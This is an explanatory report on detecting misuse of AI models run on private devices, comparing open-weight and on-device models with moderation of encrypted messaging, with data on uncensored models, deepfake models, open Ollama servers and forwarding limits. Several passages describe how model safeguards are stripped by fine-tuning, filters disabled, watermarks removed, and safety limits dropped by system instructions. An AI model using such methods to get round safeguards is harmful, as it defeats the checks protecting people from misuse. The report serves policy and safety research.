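# Monitoring misuse of AI models that run on private devices

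## What a provider can see, and what it cannot

People usually use generative AI models over the internet, on servers run by a company such as OpenAI or Google. The company can log requests, filter the output and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Many models now also run on hardware that the user owns, from a gaming PC to a phone, and in that case only the user sees what the model produces.

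Operators of end-to-end encrypted messaging services, such as WhatsApp and Signal, have faced a similar problem for about a decade. They have had to deal with misinformation, spam and abuse without being able to read the messages they carry. Their record is the closest guide to what might work for AI on private devices, although the two situations differ in important ways.

### One request, made twice

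Suppose someone wants fifty short comments, each in the voice of a different local resident, accusing a candidate for mayor of taking bribes. They first send the request to a hosted model, that is, a model on a provider's servers. The provider receives the full text of the request and of the reply. According to its documentation for developers, OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts (the user's requests), responses and the verdicts of classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories such as harassment or fraud. The company also holds account, billing and usage data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps more when its automated systems flag a consumer's chat as a breach of its rules: up to two years for the text and up to seven for the classifier scores, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

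The context of a request can be as informative as its wording. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators inferred that two groups of accounts probably originated in China, partly because their users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs. The investigators also learned about one group's methods from work reports that its members had uploaded. In a case from OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

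When someone runs a model on their own laptop, its developer doesn't receive the prompt, the reply, an account name or the time of the request. At most, a website counted the download, perhaps months earlier. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this a loss of visibility, meaning that developers can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace misuse to its source.

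In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had gone ahead without the company's model. The user's other reports mentioned locally deployed models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm their use. If the user had also edited the status report with a local model, OpenAI would have known about one refused request and perhaps nothing after it.

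Providers of hosted models do not see everything either. Under agreements with some business customers, OpenAI retains no prompts or responses after processing. For these customers, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that searches for suspicious patterns across related requests but shows staff only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models, with a temporary exception for some customers, because certain kinds of misuse are detectable only across many requests. Even a full log does not show what users do outside the platform. OpenAI found that some of the code a malware developer had obtained from ChatGPT was harmless in itself and became malicious only through what the developer did with it elsewhere.

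### Open weights, local generation and encryption

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but as Tse and colleagues note, most releases leave out the training data and training pipeline. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo a release.

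Local generation means producing text, images, audio, video or code with a model on hardware the user controls. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes the techniques that let capable models run on consumer machines. Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight from 32 or 16 bits to as few as 3. Distillation trains a small model on the output of a large one. Mixture-of-experts designs use only part of the model for each input. In their original form, the largest open-weight models still need more computing power than most laptops have.

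"Open-weight" and "local" are separate properties. A company can run DeepSeek-R1 in a data centre and log every request, so it can monitor the model like any other hosted model. A phone can also run a model whose developer has never published the weights.

People have ordinary reasons to run models locally. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for users of local models, found that these users value working offline, keeping sensitive data on their own machines and avoiding silent updates that change how a model behaves. Sokhansanj gives the examples of hospitals that anonymise radiology reports and lawyers who must protect what clients tell them. Some forum users also want models without safety restrictions and regard those restrictions as paternalism. Any monitoring of local generation will cover all of these people along with the few who do harm.

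End-to-end encryption protects content on its way between devices. A WhatsApp message passes through WhatsApp's servers, but the sender's phone scrambles it first and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) defines end-to-end encryption as encryption whose keys are known only to the sender and the authorised recipients. An outsider must not be able to learn even whether a message contains a given word (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024, *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*). But end-to-end encryption does not cover metadata, meaning data about a message or an account other than its content, such as who wrote to whom, when and how often.

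### Three ways of deploying a model

The provider of a hosted model can read requests, subject to the agreements just described, and can change the model quickly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

A vendor that builds a closed model into a phone or operating system can control the model but see very little of how it is used. Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android phones, is one example. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes safety filters that check both the prompt and the result before an app receives anything. The Android service that runs the model has no direct access to the internet and stores no record of inputs or outputs. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that the system installs new versions of the model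 in the background. Google can therefore make the model more or less restrictive on millions of phones without seeing its outputs.

Apple's arrangement is similar. In June 2026, Apple announced a third generation of its models, two of which run on the device. In a thread on the Apple Developer Forums, *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple employee explained that the error meant the system had judged a prompt possibly sensitive or unsafe. Developers who thought the judgement wrong could send Apple a feedback report, so the company finds out about a mistaken block when somebody chooses to report it.

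When an open-weight model runs in software the user controls, the developer can neither see nor control how it is used. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call these trivial for users to disable. They also note that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, but that no one could recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way because copies were already on other people's machines. A developer can still attach rules of use, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls those rules "a document, not a control" once the weights are public.

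### Where someone else could notice

An outsider might notice misuse at five stages between when a person looks for a model and when somebody suffers harm.

1. **Obtaining the model.** Distribution sites such as Hugging Face, the best-known public library of models, can see downloads. Gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A download reveals almost nothing about its purpose, and users can pass copies on among themselves.
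2. **Altering it.** Further training can strip out a model's safeguards or add harmful abilities. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort this takes. The work itself can happen in private, but it becomes visible if the person publishes the altered model.
3. **Generating.** Only the user is present. Anyone else would need software on the device that checks what goes in or comes out.
4. **Sharing.** Recipients see the content, and so do social media platforms. If the user sends it over an encrypted service, the operator sees only the metadata.
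5. **The harm itself.** Victims, banks, employers, election officials or the police discover the consequences.

The usefulness of each point depends on the misuse. Political deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of public figures, have no effect until an audience sees them. For example, OpenAI's investigators could not see how the operators of the campaign against Takaichi made their memes, but they found the memes by searching for hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The operators themselves said that the platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. The visible posts had drawn almost no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. Sharing the memes was enough to expose this clumsy operation, but it would have exposed less if the memes had spread through encrypted chats.

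Sexual images are harder to place because the category covers two situations. A fake nude of a classmate or colleague usually causes harm when it circulates, and the person depicted may then complain. Synthetic sexual images of children can stay on their maker's disk, and many countries treat possession as a crime even if no one else sees them. The earlier stages matter more for these images. Casper and colleagues report that the most common tools for making them are now altered open-weight image models, which someone has to distribute.

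A fraudster can draft and rehearse a scam in private but must eventually contact a victim, just as malicious code must eventually reach a machine. OpenAI divides scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs emotion and a "sting" that extracts the money. It has seen the first contact arrive by text message, encrypted app, social media post and paid advertisement. When one scam impersonated American law firms, the FBI and at least one of the firms issued public warnings without needing access to anyone's prompts.

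One person can ask a model for hazardous technical advice, such as how to make a biological weapon, and act on the answer without the text ever leaving their laptop. The first visible sign would then be in the physical world, perhaps a suspicious purchase or, in the worst case, an attack.

| Misuse | Possible trace before generation | Must the output leave the device to do harm? | Who could notice afterwards |
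|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfakes | Slight, since a general-purpose model may suffice | Yes, and it needs an audience | Platforms, fact-checkers, viewers, the person depicted |
| Sexual images of real people or children | Distribution of models altered for the purpose | Often, but not for images kept privately | The person depicted, other recipients, police who search a device |
| Fraud and malicious code | Distribution of models altered for malicious tasks | Yes, to each victim or target machine | Victims, banks, network operators, security firms |
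| Hazardous technical advice | Distribution of models without safeguards | No | Possibly suppliers; otherwise investigators after the fact |

A watermark, a hidden signal that identifies AI output or the model behind it, could in principle link the later stages to generation. Hosted providers can add one to all their output. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open-weight model can leave it off, and can remove labelling built into the weights.

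### How far the comparison with messaging holds

As with encrypted messaging, no server can read the content when a model runs on a laptop. Any remaining control must operate on the user's device or rely on recipients who choose to report the content.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion by comparing open weights to encryption software itself. Both are files that anyone can copy, which is why attempts to restrict the export of strong encryption failed in the 1990s. The comparison seems right about how hard open weights are to contain. But WhatsApp also has an operator, which can still see a good deal about how the service is used.

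The operator of an encrypted messaging service supplies the app on the user's phone and can redesign it, which is how WhatsApp limited the forwarding of messages without reading them. The operator can also close accounts and see metadata. According to *SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer's 2023 survey of research on moderating encrypted services, the central server in the typical design knows who is sending to whom. An open-weight developer has none of this control or information, because users choose their own software, need no account to run the model and send nothing through the developer's servers.

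Kamara and colleagues compared ways of detecting unwanted content on encrypted services and judged that user reports and metadata analysis were the most likely to preserve privacy and security. Neither method works when a model runs offline on a private device. The provider receives no metadata to analyze. User reports depend on a recipient who objects to a message and an operator who can act against the sender. On messaging services, the recipient can even prove to the operator what an encrypted message said, using a cryptographic method called message franking. But a prompt to a local model has no recipient except the person who typed it, so there is no one else to report it.

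Scheffler and Mayer note that if a sender and receiver work together, they can add their own encryption inside the service's, and no scanner could read the result without breaking encryption in general. Much of the research on inspecting encrypted network traffic therefore assumes that at least one end is honest. When a model runs locally, both ends are the same person, so a user who wants forbidden output has no honest counterpart. This is the hardest setting for any detector. An honest party is involved only when the output goes to somebody who did not ask for it, such as a voter or the target of a scam. Lessons from messaging should therefore transfer better to deepfakes and fraud than to private image collections or weapons advice.

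They should also transfer better to closed models on phones than to open-weight models, because Google and Apple ship and update the software around their models much as WhatsApp does its app, even if they see less of what passes through that software.

### How to judge a measure

Three kinds of measure appear in both settings. Friction makes an action slower, harder or more deliberate without forbidding it. Community reporting relies on people who come across the content to report it. One form is the tipline, an account to which users forward suspicious messages for checking. On-device scanning, also called client-side scanning, uses software on the user's device to compare content with a list or run it through a classifier.

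Scheffler and Mayer divide any such scheme into four parts, which apply equally well to a model on a phone. The problem context covers the harm at issue, how privacy contributes to it, who is involved and what content counts. Detection covers the method, its accuracy and where it runs. Response covers what happens after a match, including who is told. Transparency covers what users can verify and how they can contest a decision. Choices in one part constrain the others. For instance, a match from an unreliable classifier calls for a milder response than a match with a known image. Lists of child abuse images have to stay secret, which makes it hard for users to check that a scanner looks for nothing else.

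Their central privacy term is full client privacy. A scheme has it if it preserves the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of the encrypted channel, so that neither detection nor response gives the service provider or any third party new information. A spam filter that moves messages to a junk folder on the recipient's phone qualifies. If the same filter notified the operator, it would offer only partial client privacy, in which confidentiality holds for all messages except those in some class *C*, such as images that match a list. Local generation has no channel, but we can still ask whether anyone outside the device learns something new about the user's prompts or outputs. As Google describes them, Gemini Nano's filters pass this test.

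The measures can then be compared by three yardsticks.

**Effectiveness** is the reduction in misuse or in the harm from it. A count of flagged items is a poor substitute, since it doesn't show what the measure missed or whether the people it stopped went elsewhere. The false positive rate also matters. It is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags, and even a tiny rate can produce many false matches on a large messaging service. Some detectors use a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. Scheffler and Mayer take the best false positive rate claimed for such a hash, 3 in 100 million, and an estimate of 4.5 billion harmless images a day on WhatsApp. Together, these figures give about 135 false matches a day.

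**Privacy loss** is what a measure reveals, about whom and to whom. It is zero when the client has full privacy. If a match triggers a report, every false positive exposes an innocent person's content, so inaccuracy also increases privacy loss. Scheffler and Mayer warn that a small change in the client's code can turn a filter that keeps its results on the device into one that reports them, a risk that examining the system at a single point in time would not reveal.

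**Evasion** is the effort, skill and cooperation it takes to get around a measure. Measures that are harder to evade tend to flag more harmless items and give users less privacy. In Scheffler and Mayer's survey, exact matching almost never flagged a harmless item and could keep full client privacy, but was the easiest to evade. Perceptual hashing was harder to evade, but had false positive rates between about 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1,000 and typically offered only partial privacy. Machine-learning classifiers, which can recognise new material, wrongly flagged between 1 and 10 per cent of harmless items.

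Ease of evasion should be judged more strictly for open-weight models than for messaging. WhatsApp users who want to get around a limit in the app must each find a way or obtain a modified client, and the operator may close their accounts. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the result, and everyone who downloads that copy gets a model without them. Ease of evasion therefore depends on how much effort the most capable person willing to share would need, rather than the average user.

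## What is known about misuse of locally run models

Nobody keeps a log of what people generate on their own machines, so researchers study misuse indirectly by counting downloads, altered models, servers that owners have left open to the internet, and harmful images or programs that turn up later. Most of these figures describe the means of misuse rather than misuse itself. Sokhansanj also cautioned in 2025 that research had concentrated on closed models, so claims about local misuse relied on extrapolating from them.

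### Downloads and altered models

Hugging Face publishes download figures for the models on its site. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used them to study "uncensored" language models, which are models altered to remove their safeguards. Among more than 700,000 models, it identified 11,598 uncensored ones, which averaged 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 179 million in total.

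That figure is not a count of users, because an automated system may download the same file many times, one person may try dozens of models, and copies shared privately go uncounted. The average also obscures how concentrated downloads are among the most popular models. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten must account for at least 14% of the total.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives a more recent count. The company searched Hugging Face for keywords that suggest a model is uncensored, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked the pages of known producers. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates. It labelled 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as compressed copies of such models, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Merged models and harmful datasets brought the total to 12,360. This is close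 to the figure from Lin and colleagues, but the two groups used different definitions and periods, so the difference between the figures does not measure growth.

In 10a Labs' data, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025. Then someone released a tool that automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The main weakness of the count is that no human checked GPT-5's labels, and 10a Labs did not measure how often they were wrong. The search also left out private collections and other distribution sites, such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

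The label "uncensored" is also an imprecise description of behaviour. 10a Labs cites a separate study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. As users of the Reddit forum made clear, people want unrestricted models for many reasons.

To better gauge intent, 10a Labs also examined software that people had built on these models and published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It found 1,643 applications and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious because their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. The rest were ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest category overall, at 37%, and only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. These counts may not reflect actual misuse, because a public repository may have no users and competent criminals have good reason not to publish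 their software.

New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, several months before the jump in new models. 10a Labs links this to easier installation. If that is right, the number of uncensored models is a poor measure even of how many people build things with them.

### Deepfake models and abuse imagery

An image model can learn a particular person's face from a small set of photographs, and people share the resulting models online. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for image models. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. In a smaller set from Civitai and Hugging Face that the researchers labelled by hand, 2,083 models depicted identifiable people, and 96% of these targeted women.

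The "Celebrity" tag covers more than film stars. Over 1,000 of the models had tags that pointed to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. One user had uploaded 975 models, while about half of the uploaders had shared just one.

It is harder to establish how many of these models people used for sexual images. Only 14.5% carried the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", but Civitai prohibits suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid such words. Some descriptions revealed a sexual purpose by mentioning explicit training pictures. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and they state that the platforms cannot supply statistics on image generation. One download may lead to no images or to thousands. The count also leaves out models that people make for their own use or share in private groups.

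Much of the evidence on synthetic sexual images of children comes from hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, whose analysts assess material that the public reports or that they find themselves. Casper and colleagues drew partly on the foundation's 2024 work when they named altered open-weight models as the most common tools for these images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *International AI Safety Report*, an update to an assessment that governments commissioned.

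This is probably the strongest finding about misuse of open-weight models, because it concerns harmful output and not just the supply of tools. But analysts see only what somebody has shared or an investigation has uncovered, and they cannot always tell which model produced an image. The number of confirmed images can also rise because analysts searched more thoroughly. Counting public models would have missed the problem almost entirely, because Hawkins and colleagues found none designed for photorealistic images of minors. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, so the demand existed, and people who want such models presumably find them elsewhere.

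Surveys collect reports from the people affected, so they don't depend on logs. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. But a student who sees such an image rarely knows whether a classmate made it with an open-weight model on a gaming PC or with a paid website.

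### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama is a popular program for running language models on a user's own hardware. By default it answers requests only from the same machine, but some ways of installing it expose it to the whole internet without a password. Researchers can find exposed servers by scanning internet addresses and noting which ones reply.

*Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 152,137 addresses in a year of daily scans.

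| | SentinelLABS | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 293 days | 362 days, February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Total seen | 175,108 hosts | 152,137 addresses |
| Brief appearances | 36% seen in a single observation | 26.4% seen on a single day |
| Lasting presence | 13% seen in more than 100 observations | 10.3% seen on 90 days or more |
| Location | 56% on fixed-access telecom networks, which include home broadband | 57% in cloud and hosting, among the 43% of addresses with a usable hostname record |

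Neither total is the number of servers open at one time. Xu and colleagues found an average of 13,254 a day and 16,059 on the last day. The median address answered on only five days. The address of a home connection can change, so one machine may be counted several times. The daily number grew by 53% over the year, which indicates the trend better than the cumulative total does.

The two studies also seem to differ on where the servers are, partly because of how the hosts were classified. When SentinelLABS sorted the same hosts into broader groups, large cloud companies and telecom or residential networks each hosted 32% of them. Neither study provides much information about private laptops, because a machine with Ollama's standard settings never appears in a scan. Many of the servers that do appear run on rented data-centre hardware, which is local generation only in a loose sense.

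Researchers found few direct signs of misuse. SentinelLABS found 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, with standardised instructions for the model to drop its safety limits. It calls this a lower bound because the scanners could read only some of the instructions. Xu and colleagues recorded which models each server offered, which does not show what anyone asked the models to do.

SentinelLABS worried more about strangers, who could use open servers to write spam, phishing messages or propaganda at the owner's expense. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) looked for such strangers by running four fake Ollama servers for 84 days, from June to September 2026. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. In 79% of the interactions, the visitor only asked what software or models the server had. Another 56,063 were requests to a model, mostly trivial tests such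 as doing a sum or repeating a word. The researchers classed only 19 prompts as toxic, including requests for instructions for making illegal drugs. Their list of prompt types has no category for spam or phishing.

However, the decoys had no model behind them and returned fixed or very simple answers. Anyone trying to generate emails in bulk would soon have noticed and left, so real servers may well attract more abuse than the decoys did. Some visitors clearly wanted an unrestricted model, since they sent the decoys 501 requests to download one. This also complicates the scans, because a stranger may have installed an uncensored model that researchers find on an open server.

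### Malicious software and cyberattacks

Malware that calls a language model offers more direct evidence, because analysts can take the program apart. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it described as the first known AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, through Ollama, to write malicious scripts while it ran. ESET had not seen it in a real attack, and researchers at New York University soon explained that they had built it as a prototype for an academic study. PromptLock therefore shows that such malware is feasible, but not that criminals were using it.

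By late 2026 there was evidence from real attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving automated hacking frameworks, which were originally meant for testing a client's defences. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because these frameworks were widely available, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who provide illicit access to hosted models.

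The warning lists open models and misused hosted models as alternatives, without indicating which is more common. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the AI agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would lack. The attackers did gain speed, scale and persistence. This is consistent with an earlier assessment, in which the NCSC expected AI to improve existing techniques up to 2027 rather than create new ones, and considered it almost certain that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

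### How far local models trail the frontier

These findings would matter less if downloadable models were far weaker than hosted ones. The usual estimate is that the best open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues give that range, and the November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues puts the gap at less than a year and shrinking. Zhang's June 2026 master's project, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate of six months to a year by the research institute Epoch AI. All three rely on measurements from 2025 or earlier, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

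Results also differ widely between tasks, which a single figure does not show. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, scored higher than GPT-5 and about the same as Gemini 3.0 Pro on many reasoning tests. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to weapons risk.

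Most people could not run either of these models at full size on a laptop. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2025 that models that do fit consumer hardware were "just months" behind the best proprietary systems. He judged them good enough for summarising documents, routine coding and answering questions, but weaker at highly complex reasoning, novel code and very long texts.

The models people run locally are often much smaller than frontier models. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The most common size on the hosts that SentinelLABS found was 8 to 14 billion parameters. The model that Xu and colleagues recorded most often had only 135 million parameters and took up 271 megabytes.

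How much the lag matters depends on the misuse. It may matter little for fraud and propaganda. Sokhansanj cites a study that found more than half of the election disinformation written by older local models, including Llama 2, was indistinguishable from human writing. For hazardous biology or attacks on well-defended computer systems, a six-month delay could be valuable because defenders can use the time to prepare.

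### A check from encrypted messaging

Researchers who study WhatsApp also lack a central log of content, so some ask users to donate their messages. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard used this method in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh for *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (2024). They collected content from users' WhatsApp groups and examined the messages that had gone viral, which WhatsApp marks as "forwarded many times". AI-made content was rare among them, although many commentators had expected deepfakes to be widespread during India's 2024 general election.

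The finding usefully tempers the alarm of that year, but it is now dated because image and video models have improved greatly since then. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and researchers who judge content by eye will miss the most convincing fakes. Even a rare item can do damage if it reaches the right audience at the right time.

Garimella and Chauchard measured what circulated, whereas most counts of local models measure what people could produce. Circulation is the better measure for political deepfakes because they need an audience. Asking people to donate their prompts would work much less well for studying local generation. Researchers would learn a good deal about ordinary use, but someone who makes abuse images or plans an attack is unlikely to volunteer.

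### What the figures leave open

No one knows the total volume of misuse. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but describes systematic data on how common and severe these harms are as limited. This assessment covers hosted and local models together. Misuse of local models alone is even harder to estimate, because researchers would have to infer it from downloads and don't know how many harmful acts to expect per download.

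The share of misuse that happens locally is just as uncertain, because investigators usually see the output but not the tool that produced it. Sokhansanj cites a report on the 2024 elections that found incidents of generative AI use in 80% of the countries that voted. The report could identify the model in only a few cases, where the creators were open about using ChatGPT.

Even when investigators can identify an open-weight model, its user may not have run it on a private device. 10a Labs reports that the company Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it online. 10a Labs also found 110 applications that connect to Telegram, where people can chat with an uncensored model without installing anything. In these cases, whoever operates the server could in principle keep records.

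The hardest question is whether local access has added harm, because answering it requires knowing what the same people would have done without it. Some would have used a hosted model through a stolen account, and people were making fake intimate images with Photoshop long before these models existed. Zhang uses "marginal risk" to mean the increase in risk beyond what is already possible, and points out that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

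According to a study that Sokhansanj cites, a Russian-backed propaganda outlet published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it started using GPT-3, a hosted model, and the articles remained as persuasive as before. This comparison depends on knowing when the outlet started using GPT-3. When a model runs offline, usually only the user knows when they started using it.

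## Limits on forwarding in encrypted messaging

Someone who makes a political deepfake on a private laptop still has to distribute it, and may do so through an encrypted messaging app. The app's operator cannot read the message but can slow its spread. WhatsApp has done this since 2018 by limiting how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. The limit applies to every forwarded message, so WhatsApp doesn't need to know whether the content is false or whether a model generated it.

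### How the app counts

A forwarded WhatsApp message carries a hidden counter. According to WABetaInfo, a website that follows changes to the app, the counter goes up each time someone forwards the message to another chat, and it does not record the author or any earlier sender. The sender's app encrypts the counter along with the message, so WhatsApp's servers relay both but cannot read either. The recipient's app decrypts them and uses the count to choose a label and to set how many chats the recipient can forward the message to.

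WhatsApp has two labels for forwarded messages. Its *How to prevent the spread of misinformation* explains that "Forwarded" means the message originally came from someone other than the person who sent it. Once a message has passed through a chain of five or more chats, the app shows a double arrow and the words "Forwarded many times". Neither label means the message is false.

The counter measures the length of a chain of forwards, not the number of copies. Suppose a woman sends a photo to her brother, who forwards it to a family group, and a cousin forwards it from there to some colleagues. The colleagues' copy has a count of two. If a thousand people had each forwarded the photo directly from the woman's message, there would be at least a thousand forwarded copies, all with a count of one, and nobody would see the double arrow.

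In July 2018, fact-checkers wanted WhatsApp to add a label showing who had first sent a message, but the company told Poynter (2018) that this would violate its commitment to privacy. WhatsApp does count forwards on its own servers for channels, which broadcast updates to followers. Even there, WABetaInfo reports, it doesn't store who received the forwarded update.

### From 256 chats to one

Before July 2018, WhatsApp users could forward a message to as many as 256 people, and recipients saw no sign that it had been forwarded, according to MIT Technology Review. That summer, mobs in India killed people after rumours about child abductors spread through the app. WhatsApp took out full-page advertisements in Indian newspapers to counter false information, Fortune (2018) reported, and then changed the app.

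In *More changes to forwarding* (2018), WhatsApp announced a test that would limit forwarding for all users, with a lower limit of five chats in India, where people forwarded more than in any other country. It also removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos for Indian users. The worldwide limit was 20, according to Meyer (2019) in *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages*. After six months, WhatsApp extended the limit of five to everyone.

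In April 2020, in response to the pandemic, WhatsApp began letting users forward a message marked with the double arrow to only one chat at a time. It said there had been a significant increase in forwarding, which users had called overwhelming and which could spread misinformation. It acknowledged that people were also forwarding useful information, jokes and prayers, and organising support for health workers.

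| Date | Most chats a user can forward a message to at once |
|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 |
| July 2018 | 20, or 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 |
| April 2020 | 1, if the message has the "Forwarded many times" label; otherwise 5 |
| May 2022 | As before, but only 1 group if anyone has already forwarded the message |

In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation urged WhatsApp to add to its forwarding limits during elections by asking users to pause and reflect before they forward anything. WhatsApp refused, arguing that more friction would add to the harmless messages already blocked, that over 60 countries were voting that year, and that a limit in one country would miss that country's voters abroad. Mozilla accepted that these were real difficulties but thought a company of WhatsApp's size could overcome them.

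### A simulation of viral messages

Researchers cannot easily observe whether the limits stop a false message or only delay it, because nobody can follow a message through private chats. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) used a simulation based on public groups, which anyone with an invitation link can join. They collected images from 414 political groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after it. They used perceptual hashes to recognise copies of the same picture, and tracked 784,000 distinct images in total.

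Nearly 80% of the images appeared only once. Of those that people shared again, about 80% lasted no more than two days, although some were still circulating after two months.

The researchers then built a network in which two groups are connected if they have a member in common, and treated a false message as an infection spreading through it. A *susceptible* user has not seen the message. An *exposed* user has received it in a group but has not shared it. An *infected* user has shared it. The model has three parameters:

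- **Virality** is the probability that an exposed user shares the message.
- **Exposure** is the rate at which exposed users become infected. It overlaps with virality, since users count as infected once they share.
- **The forward limit** is the largest number of groups to which an infected user can send the message.

Each simulation starts with one infected user chosen at random and proceeds in rounds. Melo and colleagues compared forward limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. Under all three, a message could reach the whole network within about 60 rounds. Lower limits slowed the spread, especially in the large Indian network, but highly viral content still reached everyone because the groups were closely connected.

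The paper gives two estimates of this delay. Its results section concludes that limits on forwarding and broadcasting can slow the spread roughly tenfold at any level of virality. Its conclusion gives a delay of "up to two orders of magnitude", or as much as a hundredfold. The second figure is the best case, when low limits such as five replace the original limit of 256, and doesn't describe the smaller step from 20 to 5 that most WhatsApp users experienced in January 2019.

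How much a delay helps fact-checkers depends on how fast the message was already spreading. To convert rounds into minutes, the researchers used the intervals between real posts of the same image. They set virality and exposure to 0.1 and the forward limit to five. In India, under one way of modelling the intervals, a message then reached 60% of users within 200 minutes, which leaves fact-checkers time to do very little. It infected about half the users in Brazil in two days. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect over 80%, which is enough time for fact-checkers to do a lot.

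The finding that forwarding limits delay a message's spread but don't contain it follows partly from the model's design. In the basic version, people who have seen a message never lose interest in it, so nearly everyone in a well-connected network eventually shares it, and a limit can only affect how long that takes. The researchers also tried a version in which messages expire. With a forward limit of five, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half the users.

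The model overstates how much WhatsApp's limit restricts forwarding. It caps the total number of groups a user can reach, whereas the real limit applies each time a user forwards a message, so a determined user can forward it again. The values for virality are also assumptions, not measurements of how often people share false images.

Melo and colleagues suggested disabling forwarding for a single item after about 50 rounds, when many users have seen it but not yet shared it. In private chats, the app would have to recognise the item on the user's phone, which would be a form of on-device scanning.

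### When a message dies out

A simpler calculation shows what it would take to stop a message altogether. Suppose each reader decides once whether to pass it on. Let *p* be the probability that a reader does so, *n* the number of people in each group and *k* the number of groups each sharer sends it to. The average number of new sharers that each sharer produces is then

*R* = *p* × *n* × *k*.

The message spreads further with each step if *R* is above one and dies out if *R* is below one. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases.

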